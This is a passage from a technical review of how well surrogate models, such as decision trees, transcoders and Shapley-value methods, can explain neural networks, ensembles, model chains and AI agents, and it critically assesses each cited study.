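A network creates many regions only if its typical neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. This requires either very steep responses or thresholds carefully coordinated with everything the earlier layers do. Random starting weights are unlikely to produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient descent has trouble learning them.

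Their experiments agreed with the formula. A network with three layers of 32 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, had about 96 regions along a typical line throughout training. They then tried to force the number up by giving some images random labels, which the network could only memorise, and the count rose slightly. In another test, a network of the same size had to memorise random labels for points in a plane. It began with about 96² ÷ 2 = 4,608 regions and never exceeded a small multiple of that. When the task became too hard, training failed before the network developed many more regions.

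This weakens the case that depth alone makes a trained network too complex for a surrogate to imitate. Hanin and Rolnick also cite Ba and Caruana, who found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones. But a shallow network is no easier to read than a deep one, and a number of regions that is small for a network can still be far too many for a tree. The limit on the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of inputs. For 96 neurons and the 784 pixels of a digit image, it is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A surrogate does not have to reproduce every region, because neighbouring regions may have almost the same slope and most may contain no realistic image. The count alone therefore does not determine how big a surrogate must be. The experiments used small, fully connected networks, and Hanin and Rolnick expected the result to extend to other designs but did not verify this.

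### How often a simpler model must be wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a limit that applies to target models of any depth. Rao measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the model's outputs. Under the complexity gap theorem, a surrogate must differ from the target on at least one input if its complexity is lower than the target's by more than a fixed constant. If the two agreed on every input, the surrogate's shortest program would also compute the target, so the target's shortest program could not be longer.

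The theorem gives no error rate. A surrogate that disagrees with its target on one input in a billion is consistent with the theorem, and few auditors would object to it. Program length is also a poor guide to whether people can read a tree. A one-line program computes parity, so the 40-neuron network counts as simple by this measure, although a tree needs a million leaves to match it. No general method can calculate the shortest program for a given network.

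Rao makes two stronger claims that would give error rates, but neither holds as stated. One is that a simpler explanation must have some average error under any distribution of inputs. But a lender's model might apply one short rule to every application that can occur and use a huge table of random verdicts for impossible ones, such as those with negative ages. The short rule is far simpler than the model and has no error on real applications.

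The other claim concerns random functions of n bits, which assign a random yes-or-no output to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Rao states that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of outputs is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation that stored 60% of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about 20%. Rao's argument does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table, but it applies to random functions, and a network that has learned anything useful is far from random.

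For smooth functions, Rao divides the input space into a grid and records one output per cell. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. This is an upper bound on the size of the explanation, so it doesn't show that a particular model needs a long one. For example, a linear function of 20 inputs is just as smooth, but 21 numbers are enough to describe it.

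### When a tree of fixed depth is enough

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a tree of simple tests, drawn from a given family, must be to approximate a given yes-or-no target under any distribution of data. They prove that there are only three possible answers, and illustrate them with the task of deciding whether a point lies inside a disk.

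If the tests can only compare a point's horizontal position with a threshold, no tree, however large, can classify every point correctly, because any such tree gives two points on the same vertical line the same label even if one is inside the disk and the other outside.

If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can reach any accuracy on any given distribution, but no fixed depth is enough for every distribution. As the data concentrate closer to the edge of the disk, the tree needs more straight cuts to approximate the curve.

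In the third case, no data fall in a ring around the disk. A polygon that fits within this ring can separate the data inside the disk from the data beyond the ring. For a disk of radius 1, an octagon fits if the ring is 0.1 wide, and a ring 0.01 wide requires a polygon with 23 sides. A tree that checks each side in turn makes no errors, wherever else the data lie.

Bressan and colleagues show that there are no cases in between, where the necessary depth grows slowly as the user demands more accuracy, provided the family of tests is not too rich (straight lines qualify). If the necessary depth can be bounded in terms of accuracy alone, then a constant depth works for every accuracy. The proof starts with a depth d at which, for every distribution, some tree does slightly better than guessing. For any finite set of points, a majority vote of r such trees classifies every point correctly, and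 r does not depend on the points. Attaching each tree to the leaves of the previous one combines them into a single tree of depth at most r × d. A sampling argument extends this from finite sets to all distributions.

The constant can be large. Every function of 20 bits has an exact tree of depth 20, so parity falls into the favourable third case even though its tree has about a million leaves. Similarly, a tree for Telgarsky's n folds needs a depth of only n + 1 if it finds the right interval by repeated halving, but its leaves roughly double with each extra fold. Bressan and colleagues get the same three cases when they measure the explanation's size instead of its depth, but again for one fixed target. Their theorem does not give the rate at which the constant grows as a network gets deeper, and they do not address how to find the tree.

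### What a local explanation can rule out

Local surrogates avoid the problem of size because they only have to match the target near one input, but they may reveal little about its behavior elsewhere. Suppose the target outputs 1 if a 20-bit string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is its average output over random strings. For an odd string, knowing any 19 bits leaves the expected output at 0.5, and the last bit raises it to 1. Each bit is last in a twentieth of the possible orders, so every bit gets a Shapley value of 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025, and all odd strings get the same explanation.

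The explanation could still be useful to someone who knew that the model computes the parity of some subset of the bits, but not which subset. If the subset has five bits, each of them gets a value of 0.1 and the other bits get zero, so a single explanation identifies the whole model.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, base their definition of an informative explanation on this dependence on background knowledge. They start with all the models the user considers possible. Learning the prediction for one input rules out the models that would have given a different prediction. Learning the explanation then rules out the models that would have received a different explanation. They draw a random sample of other inputs and compare the patterns of predictions that the remaining models can produce on it before and after the explanation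 is given. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, it removes at least one pattern.

This is a weak requirement, since an explanation only has to restrict the model in a tiny neighbourhood to meet it. Günther and colleagues prove that common methods still fail to meet it when the class of possible models is unrestricted.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
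|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slopes at the input) | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and cannot change too quickly |
| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchors with less than 100% precision | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |

The proof for gradients starts with any differentiable function that gives the right prediction for the applicant. Adding a small wiggle very close to the applicant's input can give the function the required slopes there without changing its predictions for the other people in the sample. The slopes therefore don't rule out any pattern of predictions for those people. This holds even if the user knows that the model always stays within a tiny distance of a straight line, because the wiggle can be made smaller still.

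Shapley values draw on more of the input space, but a similar trick works. When the method fills in missing features independently, an applicant's Shapley values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put everyone else in the sample into tiny leaves that avoid the applicant's feature values, and give them any predictions. But a tree with at most K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a large enough sample uses them all and leaves none free to adjust.

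Anchors are informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth if they have perfect precision, meaning that everyone who meets a rule's conditions is guaranteed the same verdict. The usual requirement of 95% precision is not enough, because the exceptions could include anyone in the sample.

Günther and colleagues interpret these results as support for the conjecture that only already simple models have useful local explanations at every input. The results refute the idea that an explanation of one decision needs no assumptions about the rest of the model. They are weaker evidence about a particular trained network, because its finite weights limit how steep it can be. That limit helps only if someone can calculate it and it is reasonably tight. The definition also counts only the patterns that an explanation excludes with certainty. An explanation might make one pattern much less likely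 than another without excluding either, which could help an engineer looking for bugs. For a refused applicant who wants to rely on the explanation, Günther and colleagues suggest adding facts about the model's stability. For example, the slopes become informative near the applicant if they are known to change little there.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

To test the effect of depth directly, researchers would train networks with different numbers of layers but similar size and accuracy on the same task, then fit the same kind of surrogate to each. Existing fidelity scores can't replace this test. Craven and Shavlik's networks had one hidden layer and the research model of Ameisen and colleagues had 18, but the two studies also used different tasks, surrogates and measures. With a surrogate inside a network, researchers can make a related measurement in a single model by following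 the surrogate's errors from one layer to the next.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this using their local replacement model, which substitutes transcoders for the MLP layers and matches the network exactly on one prompt. They changed the same internal values at one token in both models, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer on, the cosine similarity between these changes was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. At that angle, even a change of the ideal size would leave an error of about 0.36, so most of the mismatch at this layer was in direction.

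The mismatch grew substantially over more layers. The surrogate's accuracy about the direction of effects declined gradually, but its estimates of their size could be badly wrong. A small constant error is enough to cause this. A surrogate that overstated an effect by 20% per layer would make it about 22 times too large after 17 layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the rescaling factors are responsible, because the local model keeps them fixed while a working network adjusts them.

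Larger transcoders did not solve the problem. They reproduced the original network's next token more often, but they seemed to predict the direction of effects slightly less well and made larger errors in predicting their size. An engineer who chose the largest transcoder for its fidelity could therefore get a poorer guide to what happens when something inside the network changes. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well and had a lower squared error after one layer, but their errors accumulated slightly faster.

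The successful experiments on Dallas and Texas, which seem to conflict with these results, used a different standard. In the case studies, the researchers usually tried interventions that ended at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change an answer, although switching them off would have been the more natural test.

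### Fewer steps than the network takes

Errors have less chance to accumulate in explanations with fewer steps. For the prompt about Copenhagen, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Part of the difference is harmless, because one cross-layer feature can stand for information that the network repeats across layers. In many networks, the numbers in the residual stream grow with every layer, so the network must keep amplifying earlier information to stop newer information from outweighing it. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. If it happens in the original network, the shorter explanation leaves out a real step.

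In a real language model nobody knows the true steps, so a group of researchers built a tiny network by hand to find out whether a cross-layer transcoder would skip one. The network has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

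| a and b | c and d | e + f | g + h | Output i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The computation has two steps because the second layer uses the first layer's output. Without the connection between the layers, the network can no longer compute the answer.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. With a strong enough penalty on active features, it reproduced both layers perfectly using eight features, all in the first layer. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and produced both the intermediate values and the final answer in a single step. The other four detected a matching pair and cancelled the outputs that did not apply. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation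 with a lookup table, while per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

The training penalty favours the table because a feature that already writes to one layer can write to another while adding little to the penalty. If both sets of decoder weights have size 1, their combined size is √2, or about 1.4, and the penalty barely changes with size once a feature is clearly active. A separate feature in the second layer would add another active unit.

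Larger problems make this shortcut harder, but perhaps less so than one would hope. A table with one feature for every "yes" input needs 1,024 features for ten pairs of bits and about a million for twenty. But the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, and the table would activate only one. The transcoder's size and the variety of its training data limit how large the table can be, and the largest transcoders have tens of millions of features.

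### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same researchers looked for this pattern in a real language model by training both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. Because both versions had the same training data and a jointly trained loss, the difference probably comes from the cross-layer features' ability to write to later layers.

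For Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much each layer's features contributed to the most likely next token on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose steadily from the first layer to the last. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

For one prompt, the per-layer and cross-layer graphs led to opposite conclusions about memorisation. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, the prediction comes partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 without them. Suppressing them in the licence changed the prediction from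 "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests that Gemma simply looks up the memorised text.

The intervention is good evidence that the general features affect the prediction, so the original model probably isn't doing a pure lookup. It does not prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct, and the researchers acknowledge that per-layer transcoders might introduce intermediate structure that the original model doesn't have.

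Readers raised several objections. One wanted to see an input on which the skipped step leads to a wrong output, arguing that an unfaithful explanation matters to people mainly when it makes wrong predictions. This is easy to test on the toy network. For a = 2, b = −2 and c = d = 2, e is 3 and the output is 2, a positive answer even though c and d match. Someone could check whether the lookup table makes the same mistake. The researchers liked the idea of such tests but held that even agreement on every input would not prove that the steps are the same.

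Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and asked whether it matters if the transcoder does so. It matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model computed an answer step by step or retrieved a memorized one. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. A single example can't rule that out, though the uneven activity in GPT-2 makes a general tendency more plausible.

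The researchers' preferred remedy was to penalise a feature's decoder weights separately for each layer, so that writing to more layers would incur a larger penalty. A reader who briefly tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal, which the researchers had not yet tested, is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent a first-layer feature from directly producing the final answer of a deep network, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

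## Can surrogates explain several models working together?

A loan decision can depend on several models. A credit agency's model turns a payment history into a score, another company's model estimates the risk of fraud, and the bank's own model combines both results with the application form. An analyst can fit one surrogate to the whole system, or fit a surrogate to each model and join the surrogates.

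Systems combine models in four main ways:

- An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their outputs, for example by majority vote.
- A model series feeds the output of one model into another, as with the credit score.
- A multimodal network handles several kinds of data, such as images and text, often with a separate network for each kind.
- An agent system lets one or more language models choose actions, use software tools and react to the results over many steps.

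A surrogate for the whole system needs only the original inputs and the final output, and the analyst can measure its fidelity directly. However, it cannot show which part caused a bad decision, which matters when different companies own the parts. A separate surrogate for each part can show this if the analyst can see the values that pass between the parts. But each surrogate then passes its errors to the next, much as transcoder errors carry over from layer to layer.

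### How errors add up in a chain

Suppose one surrogate matches the credit model on 95% of applicants and another matches the bank's model on 95% of them. The joined surrogates will give the right answer if the credit surrogate reproduces the score and the bank surrogate gives the bank's decision for that score. Each condition fails for 5% of applicants, so both hold for at least 90%. With n parts, fidelity is at least 1 − 0.05n. If the errors are independent and never cancel, it is 0.95ⁿ.

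| Parts | Guaranteed fidelity | Independent errors that never cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 75% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% |

To guarantee 95% over ten parts, each surrogate would have to match its own part on 99.5% of cases.

The true figure can be higher than the guarantee, because an earlier error may not change a later part's output. If a surrogate gets a credit score wrong by two points, the decision stays the same for an applicant far above the bank's cutoff, but it can be reversed for someone right at the cutoff.

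The guarantee also holds only if the analyst tests the bank surrogate on the scores the credit model produces for these applicants. Suppose the analyst instead tests it on 1,000 customers with a wide range of scores, and all 50 errors occur at scores between 640 and 660. If every new applicant scores in that range, the surrogate could be wrong about all of them despite its 95% fidelity. Anyone who can run the complete system should therefore measure the fidelity of the joined surrogates directly.

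### Explaining a vote

People can read one small decision tree, but reading 100 trees one at a time does not explain why they voted 60 to 40. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how much computing it takes to explain such a vote exactly. They varied the number, size and type of the voting models. Their linear models add up weighted features and vote "yes" if the total passes a threshold. (An ensemble that averaged the totals instead of counting votes would just be another linear formula.)

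| Question about a decision | A few decision trees | A few linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features alone settle it? | Efficient | Hard with two models |
| What is the smallest change that could reverse it? | Efficient | Hard with two models |
| How often does it stay the same if only these features are fixed? | Efficient | Hard with one model |
| What are the Shapley values, if features are independent? | Efficient | Hard with one model |
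| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | Hard with one tree | Hard with five models |

"Efficient" means that, for a fixed number of trees, computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no algorithm can guarantee this under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

Small ensembles of trees are manageable because a computer can list every combination of leaves, taking one from each tree. Each combination gives a set of conditions under which every tree's vote stays the same. Three trees with eight leaves each have at most 8³ = 512 combinations, but 100 such trees have up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Finding the smallest set of features that settles a decision is hard even for one tree. With a few trees, an algorithm can still efficiently find a set from which no feature can be dropped, but a different, smaller set may exist.

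For linear models, the proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. Suppose four yes-or-no features have weights of 3, 5, 9 and 14. One model votes "yes" if an applicant's total is at least 17, the other votes "yes" if it is at most 17, and the ensemble approves only if both do, which means the total must be exactly 17. Checking whether an applicant with none of the four features could get approval by gaining some of them therefore requires checking whether any of the weights add up to 17, as 3 and 14 do. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and no known method is fast on every such list. The difficult lists contain numbers with many digits, so the check can still be fast for two linear models with small whole-number weights.

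A large ensemble of models is hard to explain even when each model is tiny. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. An ensemble of neural networks is no harder to explain, in Bassan and colleagues' sense, than a single network, because one larger network can contain all the networks in the ensemble and the vote.

These results concern exact answers in the worst case. Kernel SHAP and similar methods estimate the answers from a sample, and exact methods often finish quickly on real problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that the best solvers for one broad class of such problems are a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, although large models remain a challenge. An explanation that is quick to compute may still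 be hard to understand. A computer may quickly find that 40 features together determine a decision, but few applicants would learn much from the list.

### Turning many trees into one

Vidal and Schiffer (2020) developed an algorithm that replaces an ensemble of trees with the smallest single tree that gives the same output on every possible input. It uses dynamic programming, solving the problem for small regions of the input space and reusing the answers for larger ones, and it skips regions that cannot lead to a better tree. They found optimal trees for many data sets of practical interest. Such a surrogate has perfect fidelity even on inputs unlike any in the data, which is true of almost no other surrogate.

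However, the single tree can be far bigger than the ensemble. Suppose 21 trees each check a different yes-or-no feature and cast one vote, for a total of 42 leaves. A single tree that always gives the same output must keep checking features until one side has 11 votes, which takes 705,432 leaves. The smallest exact surrogate is much harder to read than the ensemble in this case.

Real ensembles are often easier to simplify. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) says that Vidal and Schiffer's trees contained many regions that contributed little to classification. Pruning these regions on the six problems they studied made the trees much simpler and did not seem to make the predictions worse. But although a pruned tree is easier to read, it can disagree with the ensemble on unusual inputs, so an exact match is no longer guaranteed.

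### Passing credit back through a model series

A bank's model may use a credit score that comes from another company's model. If the bank explains only its own model, it may tell an applicant that the score was too low without saying what lowered it. LIME or Kernel SHAP could treat the two models as one target, but someone would have to run both on thousands of altered applications, which the companies that own them may not allow.

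*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposed G-DeepSHAP, a method in which each owner explains only its own model. For example, suppose the bank's model estimates that an applicant has a 30% risk of default.

1. Choose a baseline, which is another customer to compare the applicant with. Suppose this customer has a risk of 10% and a credit score of 700, while the applicant's score is 600.
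2. The bank divides the 20-point difference in risk among the inputs to its own model. Suppose the credit score accounts for 15 points and income for 5.
3. The bank divides the score's 15 points by the change in the score, which gives 15 ÷ (−100) = −0.15 points of risk for each point of score. This is the rescale rule.
4. The credit agency divides the 100-point drop in the score among its own inputs. Suppose missed payments account for −80 and a short credit history for −20.
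5. The agency multiplies these numbers by −0.15, so missed payments get 12 points of risk and the short history gets 3.
6. The companies repeat the calculation for many baselines and average the results.

The applicant's explanation is then 12 points for missed payments, 5 for income and 3 for the short history, which add up to the full 20. The total is correct for any number of models in the series, as long as each owner's numbers add up. Longer series repeat the division and multiplication at each link, and a feature that affects several intermediate scores receives a share from each.

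The owners can use different methods for different kinds of model. Chen and colleagues compute exact Shapley values for linear models and use TreeSHAP for trees. For neural networks they use DeepLIFT, an earlier method that applies the rescale rule from layer to layer. The credit agency does not have to show its model to the bank, but both companies must cooperate and use the same baseline customers.

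### What the baseline changes

The baseline also determines what question the explanation answers. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people would die within 15 years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When the baseline was the general population, his age and sex had a large effect. When it was only older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. An epidemiologist would usually want the comparison with older men, so Chen and colleagues suggest grouping people by features such as age and sex and drawing the baselines from the person's own group.

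A single artificial baseline can also distort the result. In one experiment, explaining an image classifier's predictions by comparison with an all-black image gave dark pixels little credit because they barely differed from the baseline. Using 1,000 random training images as baselines gave dark pixels a larger share of the credit.

### The error in the rescale rule

The rescale rule treats the bank's model as if risk changed in a straight line between the baseline's score and the applicant's. That assumption is wrong if the bank applies a cutoff. Suppose a missed payment adds 3 to a risk score, a short credit history adds 1, and the bank refuses anyone with a score of 3 or more. The applicant has both problems and the baseline customer has neither.

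The missed payment is enough for a refusal and the short history never makes a difference, so their exact Shapley values are 1 and 0. G-DeepSHAP divides the bank's change of 1 by the score's change of 4, and assigns 0.75 to the missed payment and 0.25 to the short history. The applicant would see a quarter of the refusal blamed on the short history, which had no effect on it. Both owners explained their own models exactly, so the error comes entirely from joining the explanations.

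G-DeepSHAP also has a problem when the applicant and the baseline have the same score. The division is then impossible, so the method passes back zero even if two features changed the score by large amounts in opposite directions. Apart from this case, Chen and colleagues show that the method gives exact Shapley values when every model in the series is linear. If any model is nonlinear, the method is biased, and using more baselines does not remove the bias. Kernel SHAP's estimates, by contrast, get closer to the exact values as the sample grows.

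### Tests of G-DeepSHAP

Chen and colleagues accept the bias because the method is fast. In one experiment, a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and passed them to a set of boosted trees, which recognised zeros with 99.8% accuracy. G-DeepSHAP explained the combined system about ten times faster than methods that treat it as a single model. Chen and colleagues then hid the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. By this measure, G-DeepSHAP did better than LIME and Kernel SHAP, and about as well as IME, a slower sampling method.

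In another experiment, modeled on the loan example, researchers split 22 features from a credit data set into fraud, credit and bank features. They trained a fraud model and a credit model, then fed both scores into a model for the bank. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores were extremely important. G-DeepSHAP traced the fraud score largely to the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, and the credit score to the time since the latest missed payment. Hiding the five features G-DeepSHAP ranked highest changed the predictions about as much as hiding the top five from the best methods that need access to all three models, and G-DeepSHAP was at least hundreds of times faster.

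This is good evidence that the method finds features that matter to the system, but weaker evidence that the sizes of the numbers are right, because hiding features mainly tests their ranking. One team built all three models from one data set, so the experiment did not test whether real companies would cooperate. The data came from the FICO competition in which, according to Rudin, interpretable models predicted as well as opaque ones. A bank could therefore have used an interpretable model of its own, but this would not have explained a score it bought from someone else.

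The same method can explain a model's mistakes if the analyst adds the error formula as the last step in the series. In a test on health records, Chen and colleagues converted some people's weights from kilograms to pounds, as a careless data supplier might. The explanations of the error clearly showed the problem among people who had died, because the inflated weights led the model to predict better health, but not among survivors, because the same mistake made their predictions look more accurate.

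Chen and colleagues recommend G-DeepSHAP for finding bugs and suggesting scientific hypotheses. For high-stakes decisions they prefer exact methods or interpretable models, but these are often impossible when several companies own the models involved. Loan decisions are one such case, so the method is most useful where its errors could also do the most harm.

### Tracing an image through a language model

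A vision-language model connects two models in series. An image encoder converts a picture into tokens, and a language model processes them along with the text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied the transcoder method to one such system, Gemma 3 4B. Its encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, using both text and images, and built attribution graphs from the transcoders' features.

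They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the features for Mars's appearance and switched on those for Earth's, the later features and the output changed to match Earth. For a picture of the sum "1 + 2", they found features in the middle layers that respond to the shape of a 3, so the model may do part of the calculation with images of numbers. Features that combine a thing's appearance with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

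The graphs also suggest why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for hands strongly activate features for "five", and these overwhelm the features for "six". Yang and colleagues think the encoder contributes to the mistake by emphasising that the picture shows a hand. But they did not replace any part of the encoder with a surrogate. They could only map which areas of a picture it attended to, and these maps sometimes missed the relevant area. Their explanation therefore starts from the encoder's output and cannot show how much of the mistake happened earlier.

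They also made their changes in the replacement model, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed the original network in the Dallas experiment. The Mars result therefore confirms that the transcoders' features affect the replacement model's answer, but it is weaker evidence about Gemma itself. The study covers one model, relies on people to group the features and contains few quantitative tests. It also needed a lot of computing time, because working out what roughly 1,000 features in a single graph respond to took 20 hours on a data-centre chip.

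### Tracing an image generator

*DifFRACT* provides stronger tests, using an image generator called FLUX.1 [schnell]. The generator turns random noise into a picture in four steps, running the same network at each step. In the first part of the network, the prompt and the picture pass through separate streams of layers that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders for both streams and gave each transcoder the current step as an input.

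The text stream supplied an average of 89.9% of the influence in the graphs at the first step, but only 5.4% at the last. To check that this reflected the generator's behaviour, the researchers suppressed the text features for "cat". This removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done in the first two steps, but from none when done in the last two. An explanation of only one step would therefore misrepresent how the prompt affects the picture.

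They also used the graphs to correct a fault. When asked for a white stop sign, the generator often draws a red one, because features linked to the words "stop sign" activate a feature for red. The researchers suppressed the red feature and three others, which they chose either from the attribution graph or because they were often active alongside it. They tried this on eight prompts with 30 pictures each, and a person who did not know which method had produced each picture judged the results.

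| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph did better than the simpler method at producing the requested colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph also destroyed the object less often. Of its roughly 33 failures, 30 came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, where redness may be part of what makes the object recognisable.

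In these experiments, only the layers containing the altered features ran on transcoders, and the rest of the generator worked as usual, so the results are closer to a test of the real system than the Mars experiment was. The explanation still covers only part of that system, because the graphs start from text that another network has already encoded and leave out the 38 later blocks in which the two streams merge. For features in the image stream, error terms also accounted for 30% of the influence, while readable features accounted for 46%.

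### Why agents are harder

An agent that books flights may read a request, search for seats, check the airline's rules and change a reservation. If it books the wrong flight, the cause may be a date it misread ten steps earlier. A surrogate for the agent's individual choices would have to imitate a long chain of them. Even if it chose the same action as the agent at 99% of steps, with independent errors, it would match an entire 100-step run only about 37% of the time. After its first different choice, it would also get different results from the tools, and the 99% agreement rate might no longer apply.

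In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that Shapley values cannot fairly divide credit among an agent's parts. Calculating these values requires measuring how well the system works with every possible subset of its parts, but most subsets either cannot run or are certain to fail. For example, an agent that cannot read its input has nothing to plan with.

This objection is not decisive on its own. An engineer could swap a part for a weaker version instead of removing it, and Shapley values can handle parts that depend on one another. But the resulting values may be of little use. If a system has eight parts and fails whenever any is missing, each part gets one-eighth of the credit for every success, but an engineer would already have known that all eight were necessary.

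Separate explanations of the parts are also hard to combine. An engineer might have a map of important pixels for the vision system, attention weights for the language model and a log of the tools it used. Zhu and colleagues point out that these have no common scale, so the engineer can't add them up to decide whether a failure began with the picture or with the choice of tool. In a team of agents, the engineer would also need to know which messages an agent misunderstood and which memories it used or ignored. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

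### A test on airline bookings

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions with a method that examines the record of each run. The study used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 tasks that involved finding information on the web, with agents built on two OpenAI models from 2025. Another language model checked the record of every run for six kinds of problem, without being told whether the agent had succeeded. The airline results were as follows:

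| Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the situation | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Strayed from the user's aim | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departed from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Handled an error badly | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% |

Agents that lost track of the situation succeeded in 37.5% of runs, compared with 73.5% for the others. The abstract calls this 36-percentage-point drop a 49% reduction, which is correct in relative terms. The percentages imply that 31 of the 50 runs succeeded, but elsewhere the paper reports 28. With so few runs and six kinds of problem, the gap is only suggestive.

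The web tasks provide even less evidence. The agent chose the wrong tool in 48.4% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. Even if wrong choices were unrelated to the outcome, there would be about a 27% chance of seeing none in two runs.

For the comparison with attributions, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict from the six answers whether an airline run would succeed, then used SHAP to explain the regression. The most influential answers were whether the agent had kept to the user's aim, kept track of the situation and used its tools correctly. The attributions could not show where a particular run had gone wrong, and the researchers conclude that such methods are useful for summarising many runs but not for diagnosing one.

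That conclusion is reasonable for the surrogate they used, but the experiment could hardly have come out differently. The regression received six yes-or-no answers and no information about the order of events, so no explanation of it could have identified a step. A fairer test would fit a surrogate to the agent's choice at one step, with the available tools and earlier results as inputs. Chaduvula and colleagues say that attributions for single steps can be informative with this context.

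They also did not test whether the problems in the records caused the failures. That would require, for example, correcting the agent's mistaken belief about a booking and rerunning the rest of the task. An agent might lose track of the situation mostly on difficult tasks that it would have failed anyway. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that the language model's judgements are partly subjective.

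### What to record instead

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation of an agent come as a package with three parts. For an airline booking, it would contain:

- an account of the run that links the agent's reasoning to its actions
- the evidence for that account, including the request, the tool results and any changes to the agent's memory
- checks on the account, such as a list of detected problems and a test of whether replaying the run gives the same result

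The evidence matters because an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones. A reader can compare what the agent wrote with what it did, but can't tell from a log how the language model arrived at each choice. Zhu and colleagues want tools that trace an error through the whole system, and suggest testing them on artificial tasks with planted faults. The engineer would know where each fault began, and so would have the right answers to check the tools against, which the airline experiment lacked.

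Other researchers have tried to find the step where a failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) says that language models are expensive and sometimes unreliable judges of long runs. Training a specialised model requires people to label the decisive step in many failed runs, and even experts may disagree about which step that was. One existing method avoids labels by training only on successful runs and flagging departures from them. Such a method could pick the wrong step, because an unusual step may be harmless.

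Some failures also have no single decisive step. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (August 2026) notes that an explanation may need to identify one main cause or a whole chain of events, such as the stages of an attack on the agent. It proposes a common format for recording instructions, tool results and memories from different agent systems, because researchers could not yet compare the methods consistently.

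## Does the match hold on unfamiliar inputs?

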